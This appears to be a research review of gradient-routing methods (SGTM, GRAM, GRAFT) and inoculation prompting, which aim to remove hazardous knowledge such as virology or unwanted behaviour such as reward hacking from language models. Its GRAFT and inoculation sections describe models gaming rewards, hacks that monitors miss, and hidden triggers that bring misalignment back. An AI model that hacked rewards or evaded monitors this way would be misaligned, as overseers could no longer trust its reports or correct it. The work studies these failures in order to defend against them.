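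### The absorption hypothesis

The virology model got worse at predicting tokens that Cloud and colleagues had never routed. They saw something similar when they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a 303-million-parameter model's residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They call this *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps:

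1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. These features also take part in predictions on related examples that the developer didn't route, and reduce the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

The k + d example shows how this could work. Suppose the target on forget text is 1, and only half of that text has labels. Labelled examples update only d, unlabelled examples update both weights, and d is always on. With small steps, d changes twice as fast as k, so they settle at d = 2/3 and k = 1/3. If all the labelled examples come first, d reaches 1 before k is updated, so k stays at 0.

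Data filtering has no such protection, because it discards the labelled half and trains on the rest, so k reaches 1. In the tree stories, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the forget loss more than filtering did whenever some labels were missing, and this advantage remained after retraining on 64 forget stories. When no labels were missing, filtering resisted retraining best.

DEMix, an older design, gives each domain its own MLP in every layer and runs only one at a time. Because the MLPs never run together, they can't come to rely on one another, but DEMix also doesn't show absorption. An unlabelled tree story goes through the retain MLP while the forget MLP is off, so the forget MLP can't reduce the error and the retain MLP learns about trees. Unless every forget story had a label, switching from the forget MLP to the retain MLP improved predictions on tree stories, since the retain MLP had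 been trained on far more text.

Absorption is useful because the component reduces the error that the retained weights would otherwise learn from, but this also makes the retained weights rely on the component. On an unlabelled virology paper, it keeps knowledge the developer wants to remove out of the retained weights, while on a page about cooking, it leaves them dependent on a component that will be deleted. The developer would like the component on for the virology paper and off for the cooking page, but can't tell them apart without labels.

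### SGTM

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) handles this by treating text differently according to how sure the developer is about whether it is harmless. Shilov and colleagues switch the component off on some of the text labelled as harmless and leave it on for everything else. In every layer, the component consists of 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads.

SGTM also differs from Expand, Route, Ablate in where it blocks updates. Suppose an early neuron helps the model only through a later one. Expand, Route, Ablate blocks the gradient at the later neuron's output, so on forget text the early neuron gets no signal through that path, even if its own weights are allowed to update. The weights that carry the later neuron's output back into the residual stream can still change. SGTM instead computes every gradient in full and then discards those for the retained weights, so the component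 gets an undistorted gradient and less information from forget text reaches the rest of the model.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as training on perfectly filtered data did. The resulting model was somewhat worse at English, about as good as a filtered model after 80% of its training.

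Deleting a component can also make a model assign almost no probability to any Spanish word, which produces a very high loss without removing much knowledge. To correct for this, one adjustment per vocabulary item was trained on the finished model before these losses were measured.

#### How much leaks into the retained weights

*Leakage* measures how much the retained weights learn from forget text that the developer failed to label. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This shows how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss on Spanish. Leakage is then

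leakage = forget tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run

In one run, 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The retained weights gained about as much from 150 unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from one. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed.

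Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will improve with scale, but the trend covers only models from 8 to 64 million parameters.

The figure also likely makes the result look somewhat better than it is. This test omitted the correction for artificially low probabilities, so part of the high loss on Spanish may be superficial. Leakage is also based on the loss right after deletion, so it would not include knowledge that the retained weights hold but can't yet express.

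#### Do unlabelled examples update the component?

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They ran test stories in both languages, without masking, through a model trained with perfect labels and measured the size of each gradient relative to the weights it would change. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the component than English stories did. They also produced larger relative gradients in the component than in the retained weights. A specialised component therefore seems to attract further updates from similar text.

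The retained weights fit the hypothesis less well. English gradients were only slightly larger than Spanish ones there, although very little Spanish seemed to leak into those weights in training. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The measurement also comes from a model that had already separated the languages with every label available, so it is weak evidence of how the separation begins when many labels are missing.

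### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, according to Wikipedia's topic classifier. They added no labelling errors, because articles on medicine or chemistry already contain plenty of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

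They report the results as a *compute penalty*, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would need 1% of the computation.

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

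SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Of the three methods, only SGTM did worse on general knowledge than ordinary training, with a penalty of 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper). The filtered models did better there because they used the same computation to train on more general text.

The earlier method impaired learning much more. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia using activation-level routing in the style of Cloud and colleagues, its final losses were about the same as those the weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training.

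Much of the biology knowledge that the SGTM model lacked after deletion was already missing before it. With the component still on, the model's penalty on biology was 85%, perhaps because labelled biology articles could update only one head and 64 neurons per layer. This is fine if nobody will use the full model, but it is a problem if the aim is to give trusted users a version that knows biology. A looser variant used a component four times as wide and let biology text update some shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

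#### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues then retrained all the weights on half biology text and half other text. They counted the steps until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had clearly left most of the knowledge in place. SGTM did as well as strict filtering, but it also started out worse at general knowledge, which by itself can slow relearning.

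An appendix therefore repeats the comparison with filtered models taken from earlier in their training, when their general loss was about the same as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues say this may mean SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially.

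The start of the curve is probably the better guide to duplication. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million tokens of retraining is two thirds of what an ordinary model saw. Any model would learn a lot of biology from that much text, which would make a small head start hard to see. But surviving connections could explain the fast start without any duplication.

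### GRAM

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), by Roland and colleagues, extend the approach to several subjects at once. Each layer has a large core MLP, which is always on, and one small auxiliary module per subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on. The developer decides which auxiliary modules are on based on the text's label, whereas a typical mixture-of-experts model learns which modules to use.

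Two settings control how the core and the modules train together. *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that a batch of text on a sensitive subject updates the core as well as the module for that subject. *Core robustness* is the probability that a randomly chosen module is switched on for a batch of general text and trained along with the core. The other batches of general text train only the core.

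#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report performance as a *compute ratio*, which compares a model with a baseline of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

If a model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A difference in loss would be harder to interpret because loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so the last tenth of a point can take far more computation than the first. The matching number of baseline steps comes from a curve of the form A(s + s₀)^(−α), fitted to the baseline's loss at step s separately for each subject. The curve keeps falling toward zero, so a model that beats the fully trained baseline gets a ratio above 1.

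For a forgotten subject, the target is the filtered model's score rather than 0.

#### Results with 800 million parameters

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers as core data. It added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. Auxiliary spread was 0.5 and core robustness was 0.2.

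With its modules switched on and off, this one model roughly matched five separate models trained on filtered data, both on general text and on the subjects it was meant to keep or lack. Training the five models took five times as much computation as training the one. The match held after retraining on 512 passages from each forgotten subject, but retraining undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model spread its probability as evenly as possible on the data it should forget.

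Roland and colleagues also gradually turned up the output of a single module from zero to full strength. For the virology module, this raised the compute ratio on virology to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. The core therefore shows almost no reliance on the module. The 0.7-billion-parameter model from 2024 did much worse, losing 1.939 on general text.

With an auxiliary spread of 0.5, half of the virology batches updated the core, but the core surprisingly had hardly more knowledge of virology than a filtered model. The virology module was on for all of those batches, so it may have stored most of the knowledge from them. Virology was also only 0.25% of the text, so training on the rest could have overwritten what the core did learn.

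#### A simpler rival

Branched training is a simpler alternative. The developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter for each sensitive subject. The model's weights are frozen before any adapter exists, so they can't come to depend on one, and they are never trained on labelled virology text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, branched training came about as close to matching filtering as GRAM did.

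GRAM did better than adapters on a frozen model when the modules for several subjects were on together. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, even though training had never used more than one at a time. Adding all four adapters to the frozen model made it worse on every subject. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. In a smaller test, they swapped the module types, using adapters in GRAM and small MLPs in branched training. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of module.

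#### Half of the labels missing

GRAM's other advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and branched training treated the unlabelled text as general text. On the same text, GRAM ran and updated the core and every module, and the modules were smaller than before.

| Method | General text | Forgotten subjects |
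|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Branched training with adapters | not stated | 0.85 |

The gap on the forgotten subjects is much larger than the uncertainty of about 0.01, and achieving it reduces GRAM's general performance only slightly. This is the best evidence so far that a discarded component can keep unlabelled knowledge out of the retained weights when a model is trained on a fairly realistic mixture of text.

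The result is weaker evidence for the three-step explanation of absorption, which Roland and colleagues say they have not investigated directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents. A module trained on typical virology papers might have no features that help with those documents. They list such non-random labeling errors as an open question.

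#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, with more text for the larger ones, and kept only general knowledge and virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on the forgotten subjects fell as the models grew, meaning that larger models without those subjects were further behind a baseline that had learned them. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language from any text, while large ones also learn more of what is specific to a subject.

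The ratio is relative, and Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were meant to forget. Retraining also recovered less in larger models, but it always used the same 512 passages, which are a smaller share of a larger model's training text. An attacker with more data could recover more.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than filtering, which is off the trend. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in their code. In the smaller models, each update combined the gradients of several batches, so gradients from general text got mixed into the virology module and weakened what it learned. They had compensated by training on three or four times as much text about the sensitive subjects. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the mixing but kept the extra text. In a check with 200 million parameters, the fix raised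 the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the forgotten ones almost unchanged, at 0.70 and 0.69. The anomaly is therefore weak evidence about how well the method removes a subject, but there was only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

### Reliance and duplication as two dials

An appendix to the GRAM paper varies the two settings one at a time in a model with about 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Changing core robustness gives the most direct evidence of how reliance depends on training.

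| Core robustness | General stories, all modules deleted | General stories, one module on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.79 | not stated |

At 0, the core was always trained alone on general stories, and switching a module on makes it perform worse. At 1, the core was always trained on general stories with a module, and deleting all the modules reduces the score to 0.79. The data and the architecture were the same throughout, so this drop comes from how often the core was trained alone.

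The active module changed at random, so the core could not depend on any particular one. It could still depend on having *some* module active, as the model with swapped sinks could. The modules also learned from the general stories they were active for, so some of the loss may come from removing useful skill stored in them rather than from the core being poorly adjusted to working without them.

Auxiliary spread mainly controls duplication. At 0, text on the sensitive topics never updated the core, and at 1 it always did.

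| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All abilities improve together, including those the developer wants to remove. With a spread of 1, a little retraining restores performance on the forgotten topics almost to the level of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread between 0.3 and 0.5 and a core robustness between 0.2 and 0.5. The best values could well differ in a large model, where sensitive text is rarer.

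### How much the retained weights practise alone

The methods differ most in when they use deployment-configuration training, and in what they do with text that has no label.

| Method | When the retained weights train without the component | Component on for unlabelled text? |
|---|---|---|
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Only in the short repair after deletion | Yes |
| DEMix | On all retain data | No |
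| SGTM | On 10% to 25% of the harmless text | Yes |
| GRAM | On 50% to 80% of labelled general batches | Yes |
| Branched training with adapters | Throughout general training | No |

DEMix and branched training avoid reliance by keeping the component out of general training, but the component then can't absorb anything from unlabelled text. In Expand, Route, Ablate, the component can absorb from unlabelled text, but the retained weights come to rely on it. SGTM and GRAM get most of both benefits because the retained weights seem to need only a limited amount of training without the component. In the Wikipedia experiment, they trained alone on a tenth of the articles outside biology, and the penalty on general knowledge was still small.

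Keeping the share small also limits the harm from wrong labels. Shilov and colleagues chose that tenth at random from everything the classifier had not marked as biology, so it must have included medical articles with some biology in them. The retained weights had to learn that biology without the part meant to be deleted. Choosing only articles clearly about other subjects, such as sport, would avoid this, but the retained weights would then never train on medicine alone.

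Whether the modules share a core MLP also matters. DEMix has no shared core, so when Roland and colleagues trained it on children's stories, each module had to learn basic English again from a small amount of text. It did very badly, with compute ratios of 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics.

### Objections

The most fundamental objection is that some abilities can't be separated. Cloud and colleagues found this with a network that compresses images of handwritten digits and redraws them. Even when the network was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, its compressed code held enough information to redraw 0 to 4 with the same error, 0.08. Gradient routing kept 0 to 4 out of half of the code, raising the error on them to 0.32, but only with a strong penalty that kept the code sparse. All digits share strokes and curves, in the same way that vaccines and biological weapons both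 draw on much of cell biology.

Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others. They argue only that routing could give a better trade-off than filtering. The Wikipedia results partly support this claim, since SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry knowledge than the strict filter while removing more biology. It still lost far more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did. Roland and colleagues say that a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

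Overhead is a more practical concern. Shilov and colleagues think a penalty of about 5% could be acceptable where safety matters enough. GRAM takes the same computation to train as an ordinary model, but four modules add 40% to the parameters of the MLP layers, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want the extra complexity. The fivefold saving over filtering applies only to a developer who needs five versions. A developer releasing a single model without virology could filter the data and train once, so the case for using GRAM there depends on how bad the labels are.

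All the main results for language models use loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, not what it can help someone do. Both later projects checked whether a few extreme tokens could explain the high losses. Shilov and colleagues found moderately higher losses across many biology tokens. Roland and colleagues found that the increases in the sentences they examined fell on specialised words such as "fission", as they do in a filtered model. These checks make it less likely that the removal is an artefact, but they don't test dangerous tasks. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for such tests to be meaningful, and Roland and colleagues note that loss predicts performance on other tasks well, though not completely.

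Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data, and they see removal as one layer of protection among several.

After pretraining, developers normally train a model to follow instructions and behave well. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation, an objection nobody has yet answered. They also say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to any production model.

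The forward-pass mechanism suggests that if a developer keeps a module on throughout the later training, the core could come to rely on it again, as it did with core robustness at 1, because the core is never trained without it. Deleting the module beforehand avoids this, but the retained weights then learn any virology in the later training data. A developer who wants to serve several versions of the model would probably have to keep switching the modules on and off throughout the later training as well.

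## Fine-tuning with a removable part that takes up unwanted behaviour

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) is Ward and colleagues' method for removing reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task. A monitor flags some of the hacks, and GRAFT uses the monitor's output only to choose which parameters each attempt may update. Unlike SGTM and GRAM, which shape a model during pretraining on a fixed set of texts, GRAFT starts from a finished model, which produces its own training examples in reinforcement learning.

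### How GRAFT works

The kept adapter and the one due for deletion are equally large groups of new neurons, which work beside the frozen weights of every MLP block. The new neurons' output weights start at zero, so neither adapter has any effect at first. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The reward function scores them, and the monitor does not change the scores.
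2. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus an average for the group, divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the adapter due for deletion, at double strength.
4. The model also makes some attempts with only the kept adapter on, normally at problems that leave no room for hacking. These *anchor updates* change only the kept adapter.

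Anchor updates are a form of deployment-configuration training.

The double strength in step 3 keeps the monitor from becoming a hidden part of the reward. A flagged attempt updates only one of the two adapters, so at normal strength it would change the model about half as much as an unflagged one, which would amount to a mild penalty for being flagged.

The average in step 2 leaves out flagged attempts for a related reason. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks with reward 1, an honest success with reward 1 and an honest failure with reward 0. Subtracting the full average of 0.75 gives the honest attempts scores of 0.25 and −0.75 before scaling, so the kept adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Subtracting the honest average of 0.5 instead gives them 0.5 and −0.5. Ward and colleagues found that using the full average made the kept adapter less stable when it worked alone.

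The type of adapter also matters: Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than separate neurons did. LoRA, a very common type, adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, and the corrections from two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together. If each adapter could represent any correction, an unflagged attempt would change both by the same amount, and they would end up much alike.

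### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, which had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the answer as code. The environment allowed several kinds of hack, and the monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. The anchor problems were ordinary programming exercises.

| Training | Attempts with a hack |
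|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, one deleted | about 22% |

The monitor could not detect the kind of hack that remained under the penalty, so a developer who saw only the monitor's reports might have concluded that this model never hacked.

The last row controls for duplication by using the same two adapters and the same deletion, but no routing. In that setup the kept adapter also learned to hack, whereas with routing it hacked less often than the starting model.

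The model also kept what it had learned about the puzzles. When Ward and colleagues tested it on a version of them that couldn't be hacked, it solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model (19 according to an appendix). Training on the anchor problems alone gave a slight improvement, so most of the gain came from training on the puzzles. However, GRAFT's lead over simpler methods depends on the environment. When only half of the puzzles allowed hacks, inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training, did equally well.

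### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, with tasks such as sorting numbers or naming the country a city is in. Half of the prompts allowed a hack, and each monitor missed some forms of the hack. The anchor updates used the same tasks, with a penalty for flagged hacks and one anchor attempt for every four ordinary ones.

When the flagged hacks were penalised or filtered out, the models hacked almost entirely in undetected ways. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method once the removable part was deleted. Its task performance was better than the starting model's but often worse than the reward penalty's. GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could have detected.

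GRAFT can fail if the adapter that will be deleted learns something too specific from the flagged hacks. In one environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected forms of the hack, and the model then hacked about 60% of the time even after they deleted the adapter. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model tried to hack on every prompt and never produced a sorted list that training could reward, so there was no useful skill to keep.

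In some of the small environments, hacking by the kept adapter fell only after the total reward had stopped rising. A developer who ended training as soon as the reward stopped rising would have deleted the other adapter too early.

### Dependence between the two adapters

Anchor updates are meant to prevent reliance on the removable part, so training without them shows how much reliance would otherwise develop. Without them, task performance in the small environments after deletion fell to near zero in two cases and below the starting model's level in a third. In the 8-billion-parameter model, performance after deletion was 77.8% without anchor updates and 79.2% with them, which is not a significant difference.

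After the other adapter was deleted, the kept adapter made the frozen model worse than it had been at the start, so the kept adapter must have adjusted to the deleted one's output. If the deleted adapter had merely learned the useful skill, deleting it should have returned the model to about its starting performance. The same thing happens in the k + d example with k = 3 and d = −2, where deleting d leaves an error of 4, while having neither weight gives an error of only 1.

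The reason the larger model escaped this is less clear. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor updates would become critical with longer training, since they trained the larger model for only 200 steps and the small ones for 500 to 2,000. Another flaw in the comparison is that the anchor updates in the small environments also trained the models on the task being tested. Leaving them out therefore removed some of that training as well as the protection against reliance.

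The deleted adapter probably learns some useful skill as well. Ward and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on other coding problems, with prompts unlike those in training. For four of the five prompt styles, the full model hacked about as rarely as the starting model did, so deletion had little hacking to remove. Deletion still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. These tests cannot show whether the drop came from lost skill or from the kept adapter having adjusted to the presence of the deleted one.

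### A 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded attempts

GRAFT also works on a fixed set of examples. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of leading models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, but only a fifth of those were labelled, so 44% of the unlabelled recordings contained hacks. They then gave the model 99 new tasks and prompted it to get past the checks without doing the work.

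After its removable part was deleted, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings hacked on roughly 30%, as did the model before any fine-tuning. A model with the same adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80%. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks without hacking as the model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

Each method had only one training run, and zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The advantage also depends on the prompt. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including GRAFT without routing, which solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

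A rate of zero is surprisingly low, because the perfectly filtered model was fine-tuned without any hacks and still hacked on 30% of the tasks when told to. A kept adapter that had merely learned nothing about hacking should have done about the same. While both adapters were on, the one due for deletion pushed the model towards hacking, and the kept one may have learned to counteract that push on the honest recordings. It would then continue to push against hacking after the other was deleted. The experiment does not test this explanation. Ward and colleagues note that a model that never hacks when told to is failing to follow instructions, which may not be desirable.

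### Why the kept adapter does not learn the undetected hacks

The kept adapter mostly doesn't learn undetected hacks, even though they earn full reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons for this.

| Explanation | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preempted exploration | The model already earns the reward through detected hacks, so other hacks gain it little and rarely appear | Fits the 8-billion-parameter model, where other hacks did not emerge; cannot explain the results with fixed recordings |
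| Inoculation | The adapter due for deletion already makes undetected hacks likely, so they cause only small updates | Plausible, but probably incomplete |
| Absorption | That adapter already has features related to hacking, so it takes a larger share of each update | Weak |

Ward and colleagues use "absorption" more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues, whose account includes the inoculation effect. In the k + d example, suppose an undetected hack requires a total of 1, and d is already 0.8. Inoculation is the effect of d's starting value, which leaves only 0.2 to learn. Absorption in Ward and colleagues' sense is the effect of d then learning faster than k. If d learns three times as fast, k learns only 0.05 of the remaining 0.2.

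Ward and colleagues tested whether inoculation is enough by training one adapter on the labelled hacks alone, freezing it, and then training the kept adapter on the other recordings. GRAFT did better, with one run per method, so it probably matters that the adapter due for deletion keeps learning. They also looked at gradient sizes in the small environments and did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues reported for SGTM. Preempted exploration can't be the full explanation either, because the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training in some of the small environments.

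### Supplying the behaviour and then withdrawing it

In GRAFT, the adapter that will be deleted learns to hack during the main training run. Other methods supply the unwanted behaviour from the start of training and remove it before deployment. They rely on the inoculation effect, in which a model that already shows a behaviour has less to learn from examples of it.

An instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour is the removable part in *inoculation prompting*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested without the instruction, but still often used capitals.

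They used the same method against *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented almost all of it. A control prompt that was worded similarly to an effective one but didn't mention the fault did not help.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts work better if they elicit the behaviour more strongly before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, the model had never learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts elicited the behaviour.

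*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced *preventative steering*, which adds a vector to the model's residual stream during fine-tuning. To compute the vector, the developer takes the model's average internal state when it shows a trait and subtracts the average when it does not. Adding the vector makes the model show the trait. After training, the developer stops adding it.

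*Inoculation adapters* are the method most similar to GRAFT. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. They then train a second adapter alongside it on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits, and discard the first. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar method in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, using "security vectors" trained on only 100 harmful examples. After fine-tuning on a large harmful dataset with these vectors active, their model was about as safe as the original, though they suspected that it had learned something else that weakened its reasoning.

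An adapter can also supply abilities that no prompt can elicit. Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher it did not know. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, because the model could not write in it on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

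### What is left after withdrawal

A small formula shows what to expect. Suppose the training data would raise a trait by t, and the temporary support already raises it by s. The retained weights then learn to supply the difference:

change in the trait after withdrawal = t − s

If s is smaller than t, part of the trait remains. If s is larger, the weights learn to counteract the support, and removing it leaves the trait weaker than at the start. The formula assumes that training runs to completion and that the effects add up, but both outcomes occur in real models.

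Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that much of the unwanted behaviour remained after training with a steering vector. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making things up). After ordinary fine-tuning, the models showed trait levels of 89% to 100%. The table gives the levels after training with the strongest steering vector they tried.

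| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues added the vector at only one layer. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) added it at every layer and got better results. When they taught 1,000 new facts to Qwen2.5-7B, the model also hallucinated more, but preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level.

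Chen and Arditi also observed the opposite case, where the steering vector pushes the model further toward a trait than the training data do. They fine-tuned the model on its own answers, which by itself should change nothing. With preventative steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The simplest explanation is that the weights had learned to cancel the vector and continued to counteract it after it was removed. This co-adaptation is one-sided because the vector never changes.

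A vector may also supply more than the trait it is named after. When Tang and colleagues steered against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test fell from 91.2% to 6.3% in the largest model, a far bigger change than in hallucination itself. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the steering mostly counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests.

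Wanted skills can suffer as well. In the fact-learning experiment, accuracy on the new facts was 93% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79% after preventative steering. Subtracting the vector from the finished model, instead of steering during training, reduced accuracy to 37%. Testing the preventatively steered model with the vector still on would show whether it had learned fewer facts or had come to rely on the vector to recall them.

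Riché and colleagues found a similar trade-off across nine combinations of traits. Their basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering did. Variants with trainable gates, which control how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each word, preserved more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The results were too uncertain to say how much better the adapters were than the best older methods.

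Their control experiments suggest why wanted traits suffer. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size made almost no difference, but one trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues think the new behaviour may have come to depend on that adapter being present, which would count as reliance in the case of the wanted trait. They expect the same effect to help with the unwanted trait, because whatever the kept adapter learns by building on the frozen one should stop working once the frozen one is removed.

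### Whether a similar cue brings the behaviour back

Unlike an adapter, a prompt has no parameters of its own, so everything the model learns while the prompt is present stays in the deployed weights after the prompt is removed. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could still bring out the inoculated traits fairly easily. They suggest that the model learns to show a trait only when a cue is present, and compare this to the way gradient routing confines a trait to one region of the network.

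Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how closely a cue must resemble the training instruction to bring the unwanted behaviour back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. On questions in the same format, the model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when the test omitted the instruction. When the test included it, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate.

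The results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only when the test prompt was very close to the original. Still, a rate near 100% is much higher than the 31% without inoculation, so the prompt did not simply reduce what the model learned.

The problem is smaller if the model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The training prompt itself still caused them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

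Inoculation adapters did better on this test. Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. In three setups where inoculation prompting had created such triggers, they found none with the basic adapter, and an automated search in two of the setups found none either. The gated variants had a few weak triggers, and the variant that preserved the wanted traits best had the most. Directly asking for the unwanted trait could still produce it after any of these methods. This also happened, to a lesser extent, after fine-tuning on clean data, so it is probably a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

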